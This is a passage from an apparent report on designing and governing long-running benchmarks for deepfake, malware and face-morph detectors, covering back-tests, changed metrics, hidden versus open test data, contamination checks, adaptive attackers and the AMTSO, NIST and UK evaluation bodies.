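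### Testing old and new detectors on the same recent data

The most direct way to find out whether detectors are improving is to run versions from different dates on one fixed set of recent samples. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports this kind of test on a commercial detector. Its authors work for BitMind, which makes the detector, so they have an interest in showing that its updates work. The image test used 25,099 images, including fakes from recent generators that were absent from the oldest version's training data. The video test included fakes from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

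| Detector version | ROC AUC, images | ROC AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Every version in a column faced the same test, so easier fakes cannot explain the rise in scores. But the later versions had trained on other media from the same families of generators, so only the November scores measure performance on unfamiliar generators. The later scores show how much the updates improved detection once the company had examples. For images, most of the gain came with the January version. The back-test does not show that the April detector would handle an entirely new generator better than the November one did.

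The versions may also differ in architecture, so newer training data may not explain all of the improvement. BitMind has not released the models' weights, so outsiders cannot run the old versions.

A stricter test uses only fakes made after the detector was finished. BitMind ran the April versions of its detectors on fakes from late June and early July 2026, made by contestants who earn rewards for fooling detectors. The image detector flagged 92.3% of 16,068 images, and the video detector flagged 80.0% of 17,039 clips. The weekly rates hardly changed, but three weeks is too short to measure decay. The collection contains no real images or videos, so it cannot be used to measure the detectors' false alarm rate at the same threshold.

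A living benchmark could also run every archived version of a detector on each new release. If the November, January and April versions were all tested on generators released in May, none of them would have trained on those generators, and a higher score for the April version would be good evidence of general progress. The archive that supplies the anchors could also supply the older detectors.

Back-tests on old releases are less trustworthy because developers may have trained newer detectors on the old test files, which have been public for years. Detectors that consult an online reputation service have a similar advantage, because the service's records may since have been updated to show which files are malicious. Maintainers can block these lookups or replay answers stored at the time of the release, but the newest release is still better for back-tests.

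### When the task or the measure changes

Scores can also stop being comparable across releases when organisers change the detection task or the scoring method. The organisers of the ASVspoof contests in detecting fake speech changed both between the 2021 edition and ASVspoof 5 in 2024, as Wang and colleagues describe.

| | Earlier editions | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | In 2021, separate tasks for fakes fed into a phone line, fakes played to a microphone, and deepfakes | One track for detecting fakes, another for verifying speakers despite fakes |
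| Source of real speech | About 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber | More than 4,000 speakers on many kinds of device |
| What attacks had to fool | Speaker-verification systems | Speaker-verification systems and fake-speech detectors |
| Main measure for detectors | Equal error rate | Minimum detection cost |

The detection cost weighs the two kinds of error. With false positives as real speech that the detector rejects, and false negatives as fakes that it accepts, it is

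cost = 1.9 · false positive rate + false negative rate

and the organisers use the threshold at which this is lowest. The factor of 1.9 follows from two assumptions, that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting real speech. It equals (1/10) · (0.95/0.05).

Switching from equal error rate to detection cost can change which detector ranks first. Suppose detector A has an equal error rate of 8%, and its lowest detection cost, 1.9 · 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.232, occurs at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. Detector B has an equal error rate of 10%, but at another threshold it rejects only 1% of real speech and accepts 18% of fakes. Its detection cost there is 0.199, so it ranks ahead of A on that measure despite its higher equal error rate.

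Subtracting a 2021 error rate from a 2024 one cannot show whether detectors improved, because the speech and attacks also changed. The new measure alone would not have prevented the comparison, since the organisers still report equal error rates. Running the 2021 entries unchanged on the ASVspoof 5 recordings would help, because it would provide a baseline for newer detectors on the same data.

A larger break occurred in agent testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completes 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The median task now takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The new version also gives partial credit, based on an average of 27 checks per task, and Opus scores 54.8% by that measure. Results on the new version need a separate series because the score falls by about 63 or 29 points, depending on the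 measure, even though the model is the same.

Sometimes only a metric's name changes between releases. On 6 June 2025, NIST replaced the term "bona fide presentation classification error rate" (BPCER) with "bona fide sample classification error rate" (BSCER) in *FATE MORPH*, its continuing evaluation of morph detectors, to match the final draft of an international standard.

The definitions suggest that the calculation stayed the same. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) describe BPCER as the false detection rate, where 0.01 means that one in every 100 legitimate photos is wrongly called a morph. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) defines BSCER as the proportion of genuine samples that a detector wrongly classifies as morphs. Both are the false positive rate. The definitions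 do not specify how to count photos that an algorithm fails to process, so anyone combining old and new results should also check that.

A change in the false positive rate used for headline results matters more. The 2020 report gave its main results at 1%, while NIST's current summary table uses 0.3%. Detectors usually miss more morphs at the stricter setting, so comparing the two headline figures would make progress look smaller than it was. For example, in 2020, all algorithms that compared a suspect photo with a second, trusted one had very high miss rates at 1%, but when Ngan and colleagues allowed 10%, one of them missed 16% of morphs or fewer on each of six datasets. Their report also plots the full trade-off between the two error rates, so readers can compare algorithms at the same setting.

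Maintainers who want to change a measure should report results for at least one release under both the old and new measures, using the same detectors, before anyone approves the change. They should also store each detector's score for every sample and the threshold its developers chose, so that anyone can calculate the new measure for old results without rerunning the old detectors.

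## Open, restricted and hidden test data

Old releases have to stay available so that people can compare scores over time, but developers can train a detector on public test samples, which makes its score too high. Attackers can also study the samples to learn what detectors catch, which may make their next attacks harder to stop. Maintainers only need to hide the samples until the detectors are finished to prevent training on the test, but to keep information from attackers they would have to withhold anything that helps someone evade a detector, for as long as it remains useful.

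### What attackers gain from public data

Malware developers already have better sources of information than a benchmark. *Trident* cites evidence that many test early versions of their malware on public scanners. Others have paid for private scanning. In May 2025, police took down AVCheck, a website where malware developers could check whether antivirus products would detect their work. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes it as one of the largest such services in the world, and Uren (2025) reports in a security newsletter that it had been running for over a decade.

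Public sandboxes seem to serve the same purpose. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) lists 12 well-known hacking campaigns whose malware someone had submitted to a public sandbox before the campaign came to light. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet to 44 months for Regin, with a median of 13 months. The researchers conclude that malware authors use sandboxes for testing. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found similar early uploads on VirusTotal but cautions that the submitters could also have been security researchers or vendors. The purpose is clearer in the case of AVCheck, because its customers were malware developers.

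A dataset of old attacks offers an attacker little compared with a scanner that gives an up-to-date answer about a new file. The most sensitive part of EMBER2024 is probably its challenge set of malware that antivirus products missed at first. But Joyce and colleagues included those files only after enough products had started to detect them, so attackers who copied them would be using methods that no longer work as well.

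Nobody seems to have measured how much real attackers gain from a published benchmark. About 18% of the papers that cite EMBER concern attacks, and contestants in malware-evasion competitions have also used it. The data are therefore useful for developing attacks, at least in research, but this evidence doesn't show how many criminals use them. Research on attacks also helps defenders find weaknesses.

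A trained detector is probably more useful to an attacker than the samples are, because the attacker can test attacks on it in private without limit. Roca and colleagues found that alterations designed to fool one image detector partly work on others. EMBER2024 comes with 14 trained classifiers. Withholding them would achieve little while the features and labels remain public, because anyone could use those to train similar classifiers.

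The objection is therefore weak for malware but stronger for detectors that outsiders can't test. For example, the public can't run images through a passport office's detector of morphed photographs, so an attacker could learn something new from a published set of morphs with the detector's score on each.

Training on the test is a more general problem, and the main ways of sharing data differ most in how well they prevent it.

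| Access | Example | Can developers train on the test? | What attackers can study | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open files with an evaluation-only licence | MNW | Yes, against the rules | All the samples | Buyers can't trust a vendor's score |
| Features and hashes without files | EMBER2024 | Yes | Features, labels and trained detectors | New measurements require access to VirusTotal |
| Hidden test data | FATE MORPH | No | Published scores | Outsiders can't check the samples |
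| Delayed release | Proposed | Only after the test | Samples from earlier periods | Maintainers need a new hidden set every period |

### What a licence can do

Anyone can download the MNW deepfake benchmark, but its terms forbid training and commercial use. Roca and colleagues also included only a few samples from each generator, partly to discourage training. They consider ten videos per generator, or roughly 1,200 frames, enough to give a sense of a detector's performance but too few to train one.

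Developers can use a small dataset to adapt an existing detector, set its threshold or choose between versions, even if the dataset may be too small to train one from scratch. Castaneda and colleagues reached 81% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 after training on about 1,200 images from the same collection. MNW now has more than ten times as many images. They are all fake, but developers can easily find real photographs to use alongside them.

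Roca and colleagues admit that they cannot stop developers from training on MNW, so they advise buyers not to use it to judge commercial detectors. The advice is sound, but it means that buyers, who most need independent results, can't rely on the benchmark. MNW is more useful to researchers who compare methods and publish their training data.

A licence has even less force once copies spread. The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS copy on Hugging Face carries the same evaluation-only notice, and users must accept conditions and share contact details before they can open the files. After that, nobody can see how they use the data. The sign-up form still lets maintainers tell users about corrections. A licence may also deter large companies, which have more to lose if a former employee reveals that they broke it.

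Joyce and colleagues withhold EMBER2024's files for legal reasons, not to prevent training on the test. The test rows and their labels are public, so developers can train on them. Anyone relying on a high EMBER2024 score therefore has to trust the developer's account of how they got it.

### Hidden data at NIST

The strictest design keeps the test data secret. NIST opened FATE MORPH, its evaluation of morph detectors, in June 2018, and participation is free. Developers write their software to fit NIST's published interface, check it with a validation package and send it to NIST encrypted. NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the results.

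Keeping the test photos secret is not enough if developers know how the organisers made the fakes. In 2020, Ngan and colleagues reported that detectors that examine a single photo generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false positive rate, but the University of Bologna's detector missed only 5% on one dataset. NIST had kept the original photos for that dataset secret, but the software that blended them used a technique from the same university. The detector had probably learned to recognise traces of that technique.

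FATE MORPH therefore also hides some of its morphing methods. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, report that single-image detectors work well on morphs from a tool they trained on, but often very badly on morphs from unfamiliar tools. Detectors that compare the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the same person are more consistent across methods, because they usually build on face recognition and depend less on the traces that a particular tool leaves. A benchmark built only from public tools would have made the single-image detectors look much better than they are.

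NIST also adds new methods as they appear. At a workshop in 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST said the agency had recently added two based on diffusion models, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. One of the leading two-image detectors catches about 72% of morphs at a 1% false positive rate. In 2020, every two-image detector had a very high miss rate at that setting. The morphs in the test have changed since then, so the comparison is inexact, but the improvement looks real.

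Even so, 72% may not be enough for automatic decisions. Ngan and Grother write that nobody knows how common morphs are. If one photo in 1,000 were a morph, only about 7% of this detector's alarms would be real. Ngan suggests running such detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged photos afterwards.

### The price of secrecy

Making good fakes for a hidden test set takes work. *CITeR High-Quality Morph Datasets* (Nasrabadi, Dawson and colleagues) describes a project by researchers at four universities to produce secret morphs for this kind of evaluation. The researchers planned to check and retouch images by hand, and to print and scan some of them, as happens to photos in passport applications sent by post.

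Hidden tests also seem to attract fewer participants than public datasets. NIST's log lists four new morph detection algorithms between January 2025 and January 2026. Morph detection is a small field, but the hidden malware test run by Kaya and colleagues has had no outside entries. Submitting software to an evaluator takes more work than downloading a file, and companies may worry about their trade secrets.

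Hiding test data also makes its errors harder to find and correct. Researchers could correct CICIDS2017 only because its makers had published the packet recordings. If a hidden test contains similar errors, participants will see only that their detectors scored badly. Maintainers can reduce this risk by letting a few independent reviewers inspect a random sample of the data under a confidentiality agreement.

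Developers can also learn about hidden data from their scores. Between January and July 2020, Darmstadt's university of applied sciences submitted ten algorithms to NIST, which publishes results for each dataset. There is no sign that the university did anything improper, and testing improved versions is one purpose of a standing evaluation. But a team that submits often can keep the changes that happen to suit the hidden images. In the earlier example of 20 equally good detectors tested on 800 samples, the best scored 2.6 points too high by chance. A benchmark should limit the number of scored submissions in each release, or test only each team's final version on a separate part of the data.

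Hidden samples are harder to protect when a detector runs only on its vendor's servers, because the evaluator must send the samples to the vendor, who could keep and train on them. Maintainers should treat any sample sent to such a service as public and use fresh samples for the vendor's next test.

### Delayed release

Delayed release is a compromise between open and hidden test data. Maintainers test detectors on a hidden set, publish it when the test period ends, and replace it with a new one. With two evenly spaced releases a year, each set would stay hidden for six months.

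| Period | Hidden test | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| First spring | Set A | None |
| First autumn | Set B | Set A |
| Second spring | Set C | Sets A and B |

In the first autumn, developers can train on set A and check its labels for errors while the evaluator tests their detectors on set B. If someone finds a mistake in A, the maintainers can release a corrected version and recompute the spring scores. Attackers can also see A, but only after vendors have had months to respond to the same attacks.

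*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for tools that monitor language models. It suggests keeping some tests of newly discovered failures private and having independent third parties run them. Over time, some of the tests of new failures would join the established collection. The paper also argues that evaluation should be open so that users can trust it, and notes that the most complete prompt-injection benchmarks are proprietary. Delayed release can satisfy both aims, because the test is secret while it is used for scoring and open to inspection later. *BELLS* is mainly a design with one initial dataset, so it can't show how well this works in practice.

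Delaying the release of a hidden test set is less of a problem for malware, because maintainers already have to wait for antivirus verdicts to settle. They can test detectors against provisional labels while the set is hidden, then publish it with corrected labels and recomputed scores.

The main drawback is that maintainers need a new hidden set for every period, but a living benchmark has to collect new samples anyway. The greater danger is that they run out of money or time and keep using an old hidden set. To prevent this, they could announce each set's publication date in advance and publish the set on that date even if its replacement is late. Users would then see that the benchmark has no current hidden test, which is better than mistaking an old set for a current one.

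### Checking for contamination

A test is contaminated if a detector's training data include some of the test samples. This is often an accident, because developers who collect data from the web can pick up a public benchmark without noticing. If a share c of the test attacks also appeared in training, the measured share of attacks caught is

measured recall = c · recall on seen attacks + (1 − c) · recall on new attacks

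Suppose 10% of the test attacks also appeared in training, and the detector catches 99% of those and 80% of the rest. Its measured recall is 81.9%, which is 1.9 points higher than its recall on unseen attacks. The difference is easy to overlook, but it could decide which of two good detectors ranks first.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes how BitMind tested its own detector, which trains on a large collection of media that the company keeps expanding. The researchers compared frames from each face-video benchmark with the training data of all three of their models, using perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after an image is resized or recompressed. They then scored the detector on about 1,000 clips per benchmark with no match in the training data.

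The researchers found no matches in the DFDC benchmark but some in the Celeb-DF family, three benchmarks made from celebrity videos. When they put the matching clips back, the ROC AUC changed by at most 0.017, so copies were not the main reason for the detector's high scores. But a change of that size could create or erase a narrow lead. On Celeb-DF++, for example, the detector scored 0.867, compared with a leading rival's published score of 0.851. BitMind says it is removing the matching clips from future training data.

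The audit covers copies of the same footage but doesn't exclude different footage of the same celebrities, which a detector could exploit if it had learned what those people normally look like. Perceptual hashes can also miss heavily cropped or edited copies. The researchers report that three public image collections also had no overlap, but they mention no such check for Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose images had circulated on social media and could have entered the training data.

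Only BitMind could carry out this audit, because outsiders don't have its training data. A benchmark could make such checks routine by asking developers to submit hashes of their training samples. The maintainers would compare these with hashes of the test set and report each detector's score with and without the matching samples. A dishonest developer could leave some hashes out, but the check would catch most accidental overlap.

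Maintainers can also check for contamination without developers' help by splitting a release at random into two halves, publishing one and keeping the other hidden. A detector developed without access to either half should do about equally well on both. With 2,000 attacks in each half and a recall of about 90%, the difference in recall has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so a lead of more than about two points on the public half would be suspicious. This test also catches developers who never trained on the public half but chose their settings based on their scores on it, which a search for copies cannot reveal.

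### Legal limits

Copyright can make harmless programs harder for malware researchers to share than harmful ones. SOREL-20M, another large dataset, includes malicious programs that its makers disarmed so that they can't run. Joyce and colleagues note that they are "still legally unable to provide benign files". Open-source licences usually allow sharing, so maintainers could release a set of open-source programs in full, but it would lack most of the commercial software that people use.

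Privacy is the main limit on releasing emails, chatbot prompts and network traffic. Maintainers can remove names and addresses, but the rest of a message may still identify its author. This may also remove details that a detector needs, such as the sender's address in a phishing email. With hidden testing, a company can keep its customers' messages on its own computers and publish only scores. The company still needs a legal right to use the messages for testing, which its customers may never have given.

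Using people's faces and voices raises the question of consent. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026) criticises earlier deepfake datasets because their makers mostly collected videos of people without asking them, whereas DeepSpeak uses volunteers. Roca and colleagues chose the voices of 206 dead people for some of MNW's fake speech because university ethics board rules do not cover the dead. Relatives may still object, and some places give heirs rights over a dead person's voice.

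NIST's 2026 *GenAI* evaluation of deepfake detectors uses no real people. It starts with realistic AI-generated faces, then swaps faces and bodies or changes the context. This protects privacy but changes what the test measures. If the unaltered faces count as genuine, a detector that correctly recognises them as AI-generated will appear to raise false alarms.

The need for permission can also limit a comparison. BitMind left out Chameleon, a set of generated images that people find hard to recognise as fake, because it was still waiting for permission to use the images. Its published results therefore cover fewer difficult images than they could have.

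Some material cannot go into any shared dataset. In many countries it is a crime even to possess sexual images of children, so only authorised organisations can test detectors on them. These organisations can run other people's detectors and publish the error rates. Jailbreak benchmarks rarely need such strict measures. Maintainers can publish the prompts and labels but leave out any chatbot answers that contain dangerous instructions.

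### Attackers who aim at one detector

None of these access rules solves a deeper problem with archives of past attacks. An archive shows how often a detector misses the attacks that people have used so far, but someone who targets that detector can choose whatever it handles worst. If w is the share of past attacks of each type and m is the detector's miss rate on that type, then

miss rate on the benchmark = Σ w · m ≤ largest m

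Suppose 80% of past attacks are of a type the detector misses 5% of the time, 15% are of a type it misses 10% of the time, and 5% are of a type it misses 60% of the time. The benchmark gives an overall miss rate of 8.5%. An attacker who discovers the third type and uses only that will succeed 60% of the time. The Bologna morph detector, which did well on only one technique, is a more extreme real case.

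Attackers can also try again. An attack with a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that catches one attack will usually catch a close copy. But attackers can learn from their failures, which raises their chances.

The simplest improvement is to report the miss rate for every attack type that has enough samples, and show the worst rate next to the average. These rates still cover only known attack types, so some benchmarks add samples that researchers have altered to mislead detectors. The first version of MNW includes 250 such images.

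RAID is a larger collection of this kind, containing images altered to fool a group of seven detectors. The table shows how BitMind's image detector, which was not one of the seven, performed as the permitted alteration increased.

| Permitted alteration | ROC AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.969 | 71.0% |
| 8 | 0.894 | 43.6% |
| 16 | 0.821 | 26.1% |
| 32 | 0.695 | 11.4% |

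At the lowest level of alteration, ROC AUC falls by less than 0.08, but BitMind's detector catches nearly 40% fewer fakes at the strict threshold. Nobody had tailored these images to the detector, and an attacker who could test against it directly would probably fool it more often. But people may notice the larger alterations, so NIST's 2026 evaluation requires altered images to still look realistic to human judges.

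A published set of altered images soon becomes another fixed test, since developers can train on it. A living benchmark should instead commission new attacks for each release, as the organisers of ASVspoof 5 did, and keep them hidden until the next release. It could also give a team of testers a fixed number of attempts against each submitted detector and report how the miss rate changes after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The measured miss rates would be a minimum, because a real attacker may have more skill or patience than the testers, but they would help operators decide how many attempts to allow. A detector that withstands ten attempts and fails after 100 may be adequate for a service that locks an account after five, but not for one that allows unlimited queries.

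## Who runs the benchmark and who may change it

Commissioning new attacks for every release and keeping them hidden takes staff, money and enough independence to disappoint the companies whose detectors do badly. For each release, the organisation in charge must also decide which samples enter, which label stands when people disagree, when the release closes, how to correct errors, when to retire old data, and who pays. Each decision can affect detectors' scores. A lab that depends on vendors' fees, for example, has a reason to accept their complaints about labels, and a group with no money for a new release has a reason to keep using the old one.

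Four kinds of organisation run or regulate shared tests of detectors. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an industry body of security vendors and testing labs. NIST, a US government agency, evaluates face-morph detectors. A consortium of a company, a university and a human rights organisation maintains the MNW deepfake benchmark, and a research group built LAMDA, an Android malware dataset.

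| Decision | AMTSO | NIST | MNW | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which samples enter | The lab running each test | NIST | The three partners | The researchers, using apps from AndroZoo |
| Which label stands | The lab, after any disputes | NIST | Known for generated fakes; WITNESS's experts judge real cases | A fixed threshold of VirusTotal detections |
| When a release closes | The lab, in its test plan | No fixed releases; NIST adds results as algorithms arrive | The partners, each spring and autumn | The researchers |
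| Who can change the rules | Members, by vote | NIST | The partners | The researchers |

### How AMTSO works

AMTSO describes itself as a non-profit with over 60 members, mainly security vendors and test labs, who elect its board and vote on major issues. Academics and reviewers can also join. Members pay annual fees, and volunteers do most of the work. AMTSO does not test products itself. Its US tax category is 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues.

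AMTSO's main product, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), sets rules for how labs and vendors deal with each other. The lab chooses the attacks and the scoring but must follow a set procedure for the rest. It must announce a test plan at least five business days before testing starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so this is a little over a week. The plan describes the test's purpose, method and scoring, and where the samples come from.

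A vendor can then become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants must disclose conflicts of interest and any feature that makes their product behave differently in tests. In return, they can check how the lab has configured their product and publish comments on the results. A vendor may ask the lab to leave its product out, but the lab can refuse. During the test, vendors must not change a product specifically to affect the results, though ordinary updates can continue.

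After the test, the lab must report who funded it, what other services the lab sells to vendors, and whether it knows of any vendor that had already seen the samples. AMTSO checks the paperwork and publishes a compliance report. AMTSO states that compliance is not an endorsement and does not guarantee accurate results.

These disclosures are useful, and few academic benchmarks require as much. The weakest part concerns disputes, because a lab may let every vendor challenge its results, only participants, or only clients who pay it for consultancy. Suppose a lab labels 1,000 pages as phishing, but 40 are harmless. Detectors A and B each miss 30 of the real phishing pages. A also correctly passes 20 of the harmless pages, and B passes the other 20, so the lab records 50 misses for each, or 5%. If only A's vendor can dispute results, the lab removes the 20 harmless pages that A passed. A's recorded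 miss rate falls to 3.1% (30 of 980) while B's rises to 5.1% (50 of 980), even though the two detectors are equally good.

The lab must disclose that it excluded some vendors, but readers can't work out the correct scores from that disclosure. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) say that a case found unsuitable after a dispute should be removed from every product's results, which is fairer than removing it only for the vendor who complained. In the example, the lab had already done this, but B's score was still wrong because nobody had challenged the pages that B passed.

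### The shared malware feed

AMTSO also runs two systems for sharing samples, the Real Time Threat List and ThreatList. They carry recent and widespread malware along with data from the field. They fill a gap left by VirusTotal's feed, which shows which files people uploaded but gives little information about how many computers a malware family has reached. A third version of the Real Time Threat List is in development, according to AMTSO's (2026) newsletter of 19 June.

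Vendors may also read the feed. If a product recognises a file because its maker received a copy last week, the result reflects which feeds the maker subscribes to. The 2019 standard tells labs to disclose when samples come from feeds that only some vendors can see, and the scam and phishing guidelines warn labs that security companies probably have access to any third-party source. A living benchmark could use such a feed for training data and to estimate how common each family is, then take its test samples from a source vendors can't see.

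### The NSS Labs dispute

The most serious challenge to AMTSO came from one of its own members, NSS Labs, a US company that tested security products. In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, NSS Labs alleged that vendors had agreed at a meeting in February 2017 that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with labs that didn't follow it. AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018. Within days, a Symantec representative emailed members that his company would not deal with a testing company that ignored it.

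NSS Labs objected mainly to the advance notice. It argued that vendors who know how a lab will test their products can prepare them for that test, so customers get a false impression of how secure they are. It also complained that vendors could easily outvote the labs in AMTSO, which were a small minority.

AMTSO replied that it had been a forum for both vendors and testers for ten years, that the standard was voluntary, and that the claim that only vendors drove the organisation "just isn't true". But AMTSO accepted in a court filing that vendors "do numerically outnumber testers" among its members, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019).

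The department intervened because US law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims. Courts treat certain agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of how much they harmed the market. A standards body escapes that treatment if its procedures meet several conditions, including a balance of interests, so that no single group dominates. The department argued that AMTSO had not yet shown that it met this condition, though it did not say that AMTSO had broken the law. It added that a high voting threshold, such as 70%, does not guarantee balance if one group holds most of the votes.

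In August 2019 the court dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. It found no facts in the complaint suggesting that AMTSO had joined a boycott, since the standard was not mandatory and AMTSO neither sells security products nor hires labs. ESET had voted against the standard. Symantec had not contested the conspiracy allegations at that stage, and the court dismissed the claims against it on other grounds. TechTarget reported that one reason was that NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. The court did not decide whether AMTSO's procedures were balanced.

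NSS Labs filed an amended complaint at the end of August, then dropped the case in December without giving up the right to sue again, as NSS Labs (2019) announced. In its *Order Denying Defendant AMTSO's Motion for Attorney's Fees* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California declined to make NSS Labs pay AMTSO's legal costs, which closed the matter. No court heard evidence on whether vendors had agreed to a boycott.

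NSS Labs was not fully reliable either. In a separate settlement with CrowdStrike, it admitted that negative test results were incomplete, retracted them and apologised. The AMTSO standard requires labs to contact the vendor when a result looks badly wrong, a rule that might have caught such a problem before publication.

Advance notice of the method seems defensible. Developers of academic detectors know a benchmark's rules before they enter, and NIST publishes the interface that its participants must use. Advance notice becomes dangerous when vendors can update their products at any time. The standard forbids updates intended to affect a test and permits ordinary ones, but an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, so the standard relies largely on vendors' honesty.

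The standard may also be less voluntary than AMTSO suggests, because labs depend on vendors for private contracts and sometimes for entry fees, and may have little choice if vendors insist on it. MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy* reported that three other labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and SKD Labs, had also pushed back. Since then, AV-Test has submitted tests for AMTSO's compliance reports, and the head of SKD Labs joined AMTSO's board in 2020. The standard may have won these two labs over, or they may have decided that they could not do business without it, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

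### Who writes the rules now

AMTSO names the people who worked on its documents, and the table counts them by employer. The testers include AppEsteem, which tests how products handle unwanted software. "Others" are AMTSO staff and one individual member.

| Document | Vendors | Testers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Protocol Standard, 2019 version | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Scam and phishing guidelines, May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
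| Draft guidelines on agentic products, June 2026 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Vendors dominated the group behind the 2019 standard, although an NSS Labs employee had worked on an earlier version. The group behind the newest document is much better balanced, but four of its six vendor contributors worked for Gen Digital or for Avira, which Gen owns. The counts also don't cover the final vote, which is open to all members.

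The same companies then face tests under the rules they helped to write. AMTSO's *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) lists six vendors in a test published in July. Three of them, F-Secure, Gen Digital and McAfee, had contributed to the scam and phishing guidelines, as had Artifact Security, the lab that ran the test. The lab's founder, Stefan Dumitrascu, was by then AMTSO's president and chief executive, and is a named author of both 2026 documents. Nothing suggests that the test was unfair, but AMTSO also judges whether tests comply with its standard, and someone other than Dumitrascu should judge those run by the lab he founded.

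The texts themselves are sensible and don't obviously favour vendors. Under the scam and phishing guidelines, labs should confirm that a page is still online when they test it, include legitimate sites and messages, and explain how they score ambiguous warnings. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) cover products that protect AI agents, which can use tools and act for a user. Under the June draft, an attack qualifies as a test case only if it does harm when the security product is switched off. Labs must also separately record cases where the AI model itself refuses to do something harmful.

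That rule can change a score a lot. Suppose a lab prepares 200 attacks, and an update to the AI model makes 40 of them fail even without the product. The product stops 120 of the remaining 160, which is 75%. Counting the 40 as misses would give 60%, and counting them as stopped by the product would give 80%. The draft suggests checking the attacks both before and after the test, because the model could change during it. If a jailbreak or prompt-injection benchmark scores attacks by whether they work, its maintainers would need a similar rule for when to remove an old attack.

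On samples that vendors supply, the draft tells labs to avoid giving too much weight to any single company and to report each source's share where feasible, but it sets no limit. If a vendor supplies a share w of the attacks, its score rises by

w · (detection rate on its own samples − detection rate on the rest)

If a vendor catches 95% of the samples it supplied and 75% of the rest, supplying 30% of the test raises its score by six percentage points, and supplying 10% raises it by two. Either gain could decide a close ranking. Labs could publish a second score that excludes all samples supplied by tested vendors.

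AMTSO also works quickly. Its newsletter of 8 April (AMTSO, 2026) announced that members would hear proposals for a project on AI agent security. The draft came out on 18 June, and anyone could comment until 20 July. AMTSO's *Documents* page gives 2 September as the date of adoption, about five months after the proposals. The scam and phishing guidelines took less than two months from public draft to adoption, and AMTSO (2026) reported that the comments had required few changes. Academic groups have taken years to revise a benchmark, though collecting data is harder than writing guidelines.

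### Government evaluators

NIST makes all the decisions about its morph evaluation. Developers accept a participation agreement and have no vote on the test data or the measures. This avoids AMTSO's main weakness. As a public agency, NIST also has no products to sell. The evaluation has run since 2018, longer than most academic benchmarks.

NIST keeps a public log of changes, with six dated entries between January 2025 and January 2026. Most report new results, and one announces guidance for organisations that use morph detectors. NIST also added each detector's running time to its leaderboard in February 2025, and has since opened a separate track for software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph.

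None of the six entries mentions a change to the test photographs, and NIST may not have made any in that period. But a user comparing results from two reports needs to know whether the photographs changed, and in a hidden test only the evaluator can tell them. The evaluator could identify each version of the data without revealing anything about the photographs.

The UK government has chosen much greater secrecy. On 5 February 2026, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced what it called a world-first framework for evaluating deepfake detectors. The government planned to develop the framework with Microsoft and other technology companies, academics and experts, test detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and then use the framework to set expectations for industry. In late January, a four-day event funded by the government and hosted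 by Microsoft had brought together more than 350 people to identify real, fake and partly altered media.

A member of Parliament asked whether the Home Office would publish an evaluation of the framework. Jess Phillips, the minister responsible, refused to release the framework itself because, she said in her answer of 17 February, publication could help adversaries get around defences (Phillips, 2026, *Disinformation*). In a second answer the same day, she listed what the framework measures: accuracy, false positive and false negative rates, resistance to deliberate attacks, and how well a tool works for investigators who handle large volumes of material. The results are meant to guide purchases by government and the police.

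Two days later, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* named the public bodies involved, including the Home Office, the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute. It said the results would set new standards for industry "once complete". In March the science ministry (DSIT) published *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), but that is a market study it had commissioned in late 2024, not a product of the framework. The government does not appear to have published any test results, scoring rules or timetable since.

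Phillips's argument is a good reason to hide the test samples, and perhaps the methods used to attack detectors, but not everything else. NIST conceals its photographs and some of its morphing methods, but publishes its error measures, the interface and every algorithm's results. An attacker learns very little from the false positive rate at which an evaluator compares detectors, or from the procedure for correcting a label. Companies need to be able to read a standard to prepare for it.

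Secrecy also makes the criticism of AMTSO harder to answer for the UK framework. Technology companies are helping to create the framework, and some may sell detectors that it will assess. Outsiders can count the vendors in AMTSO's lists of contributors, but they can't tell which companies influenced which rules in the UK framework.

### Consortia and research groups

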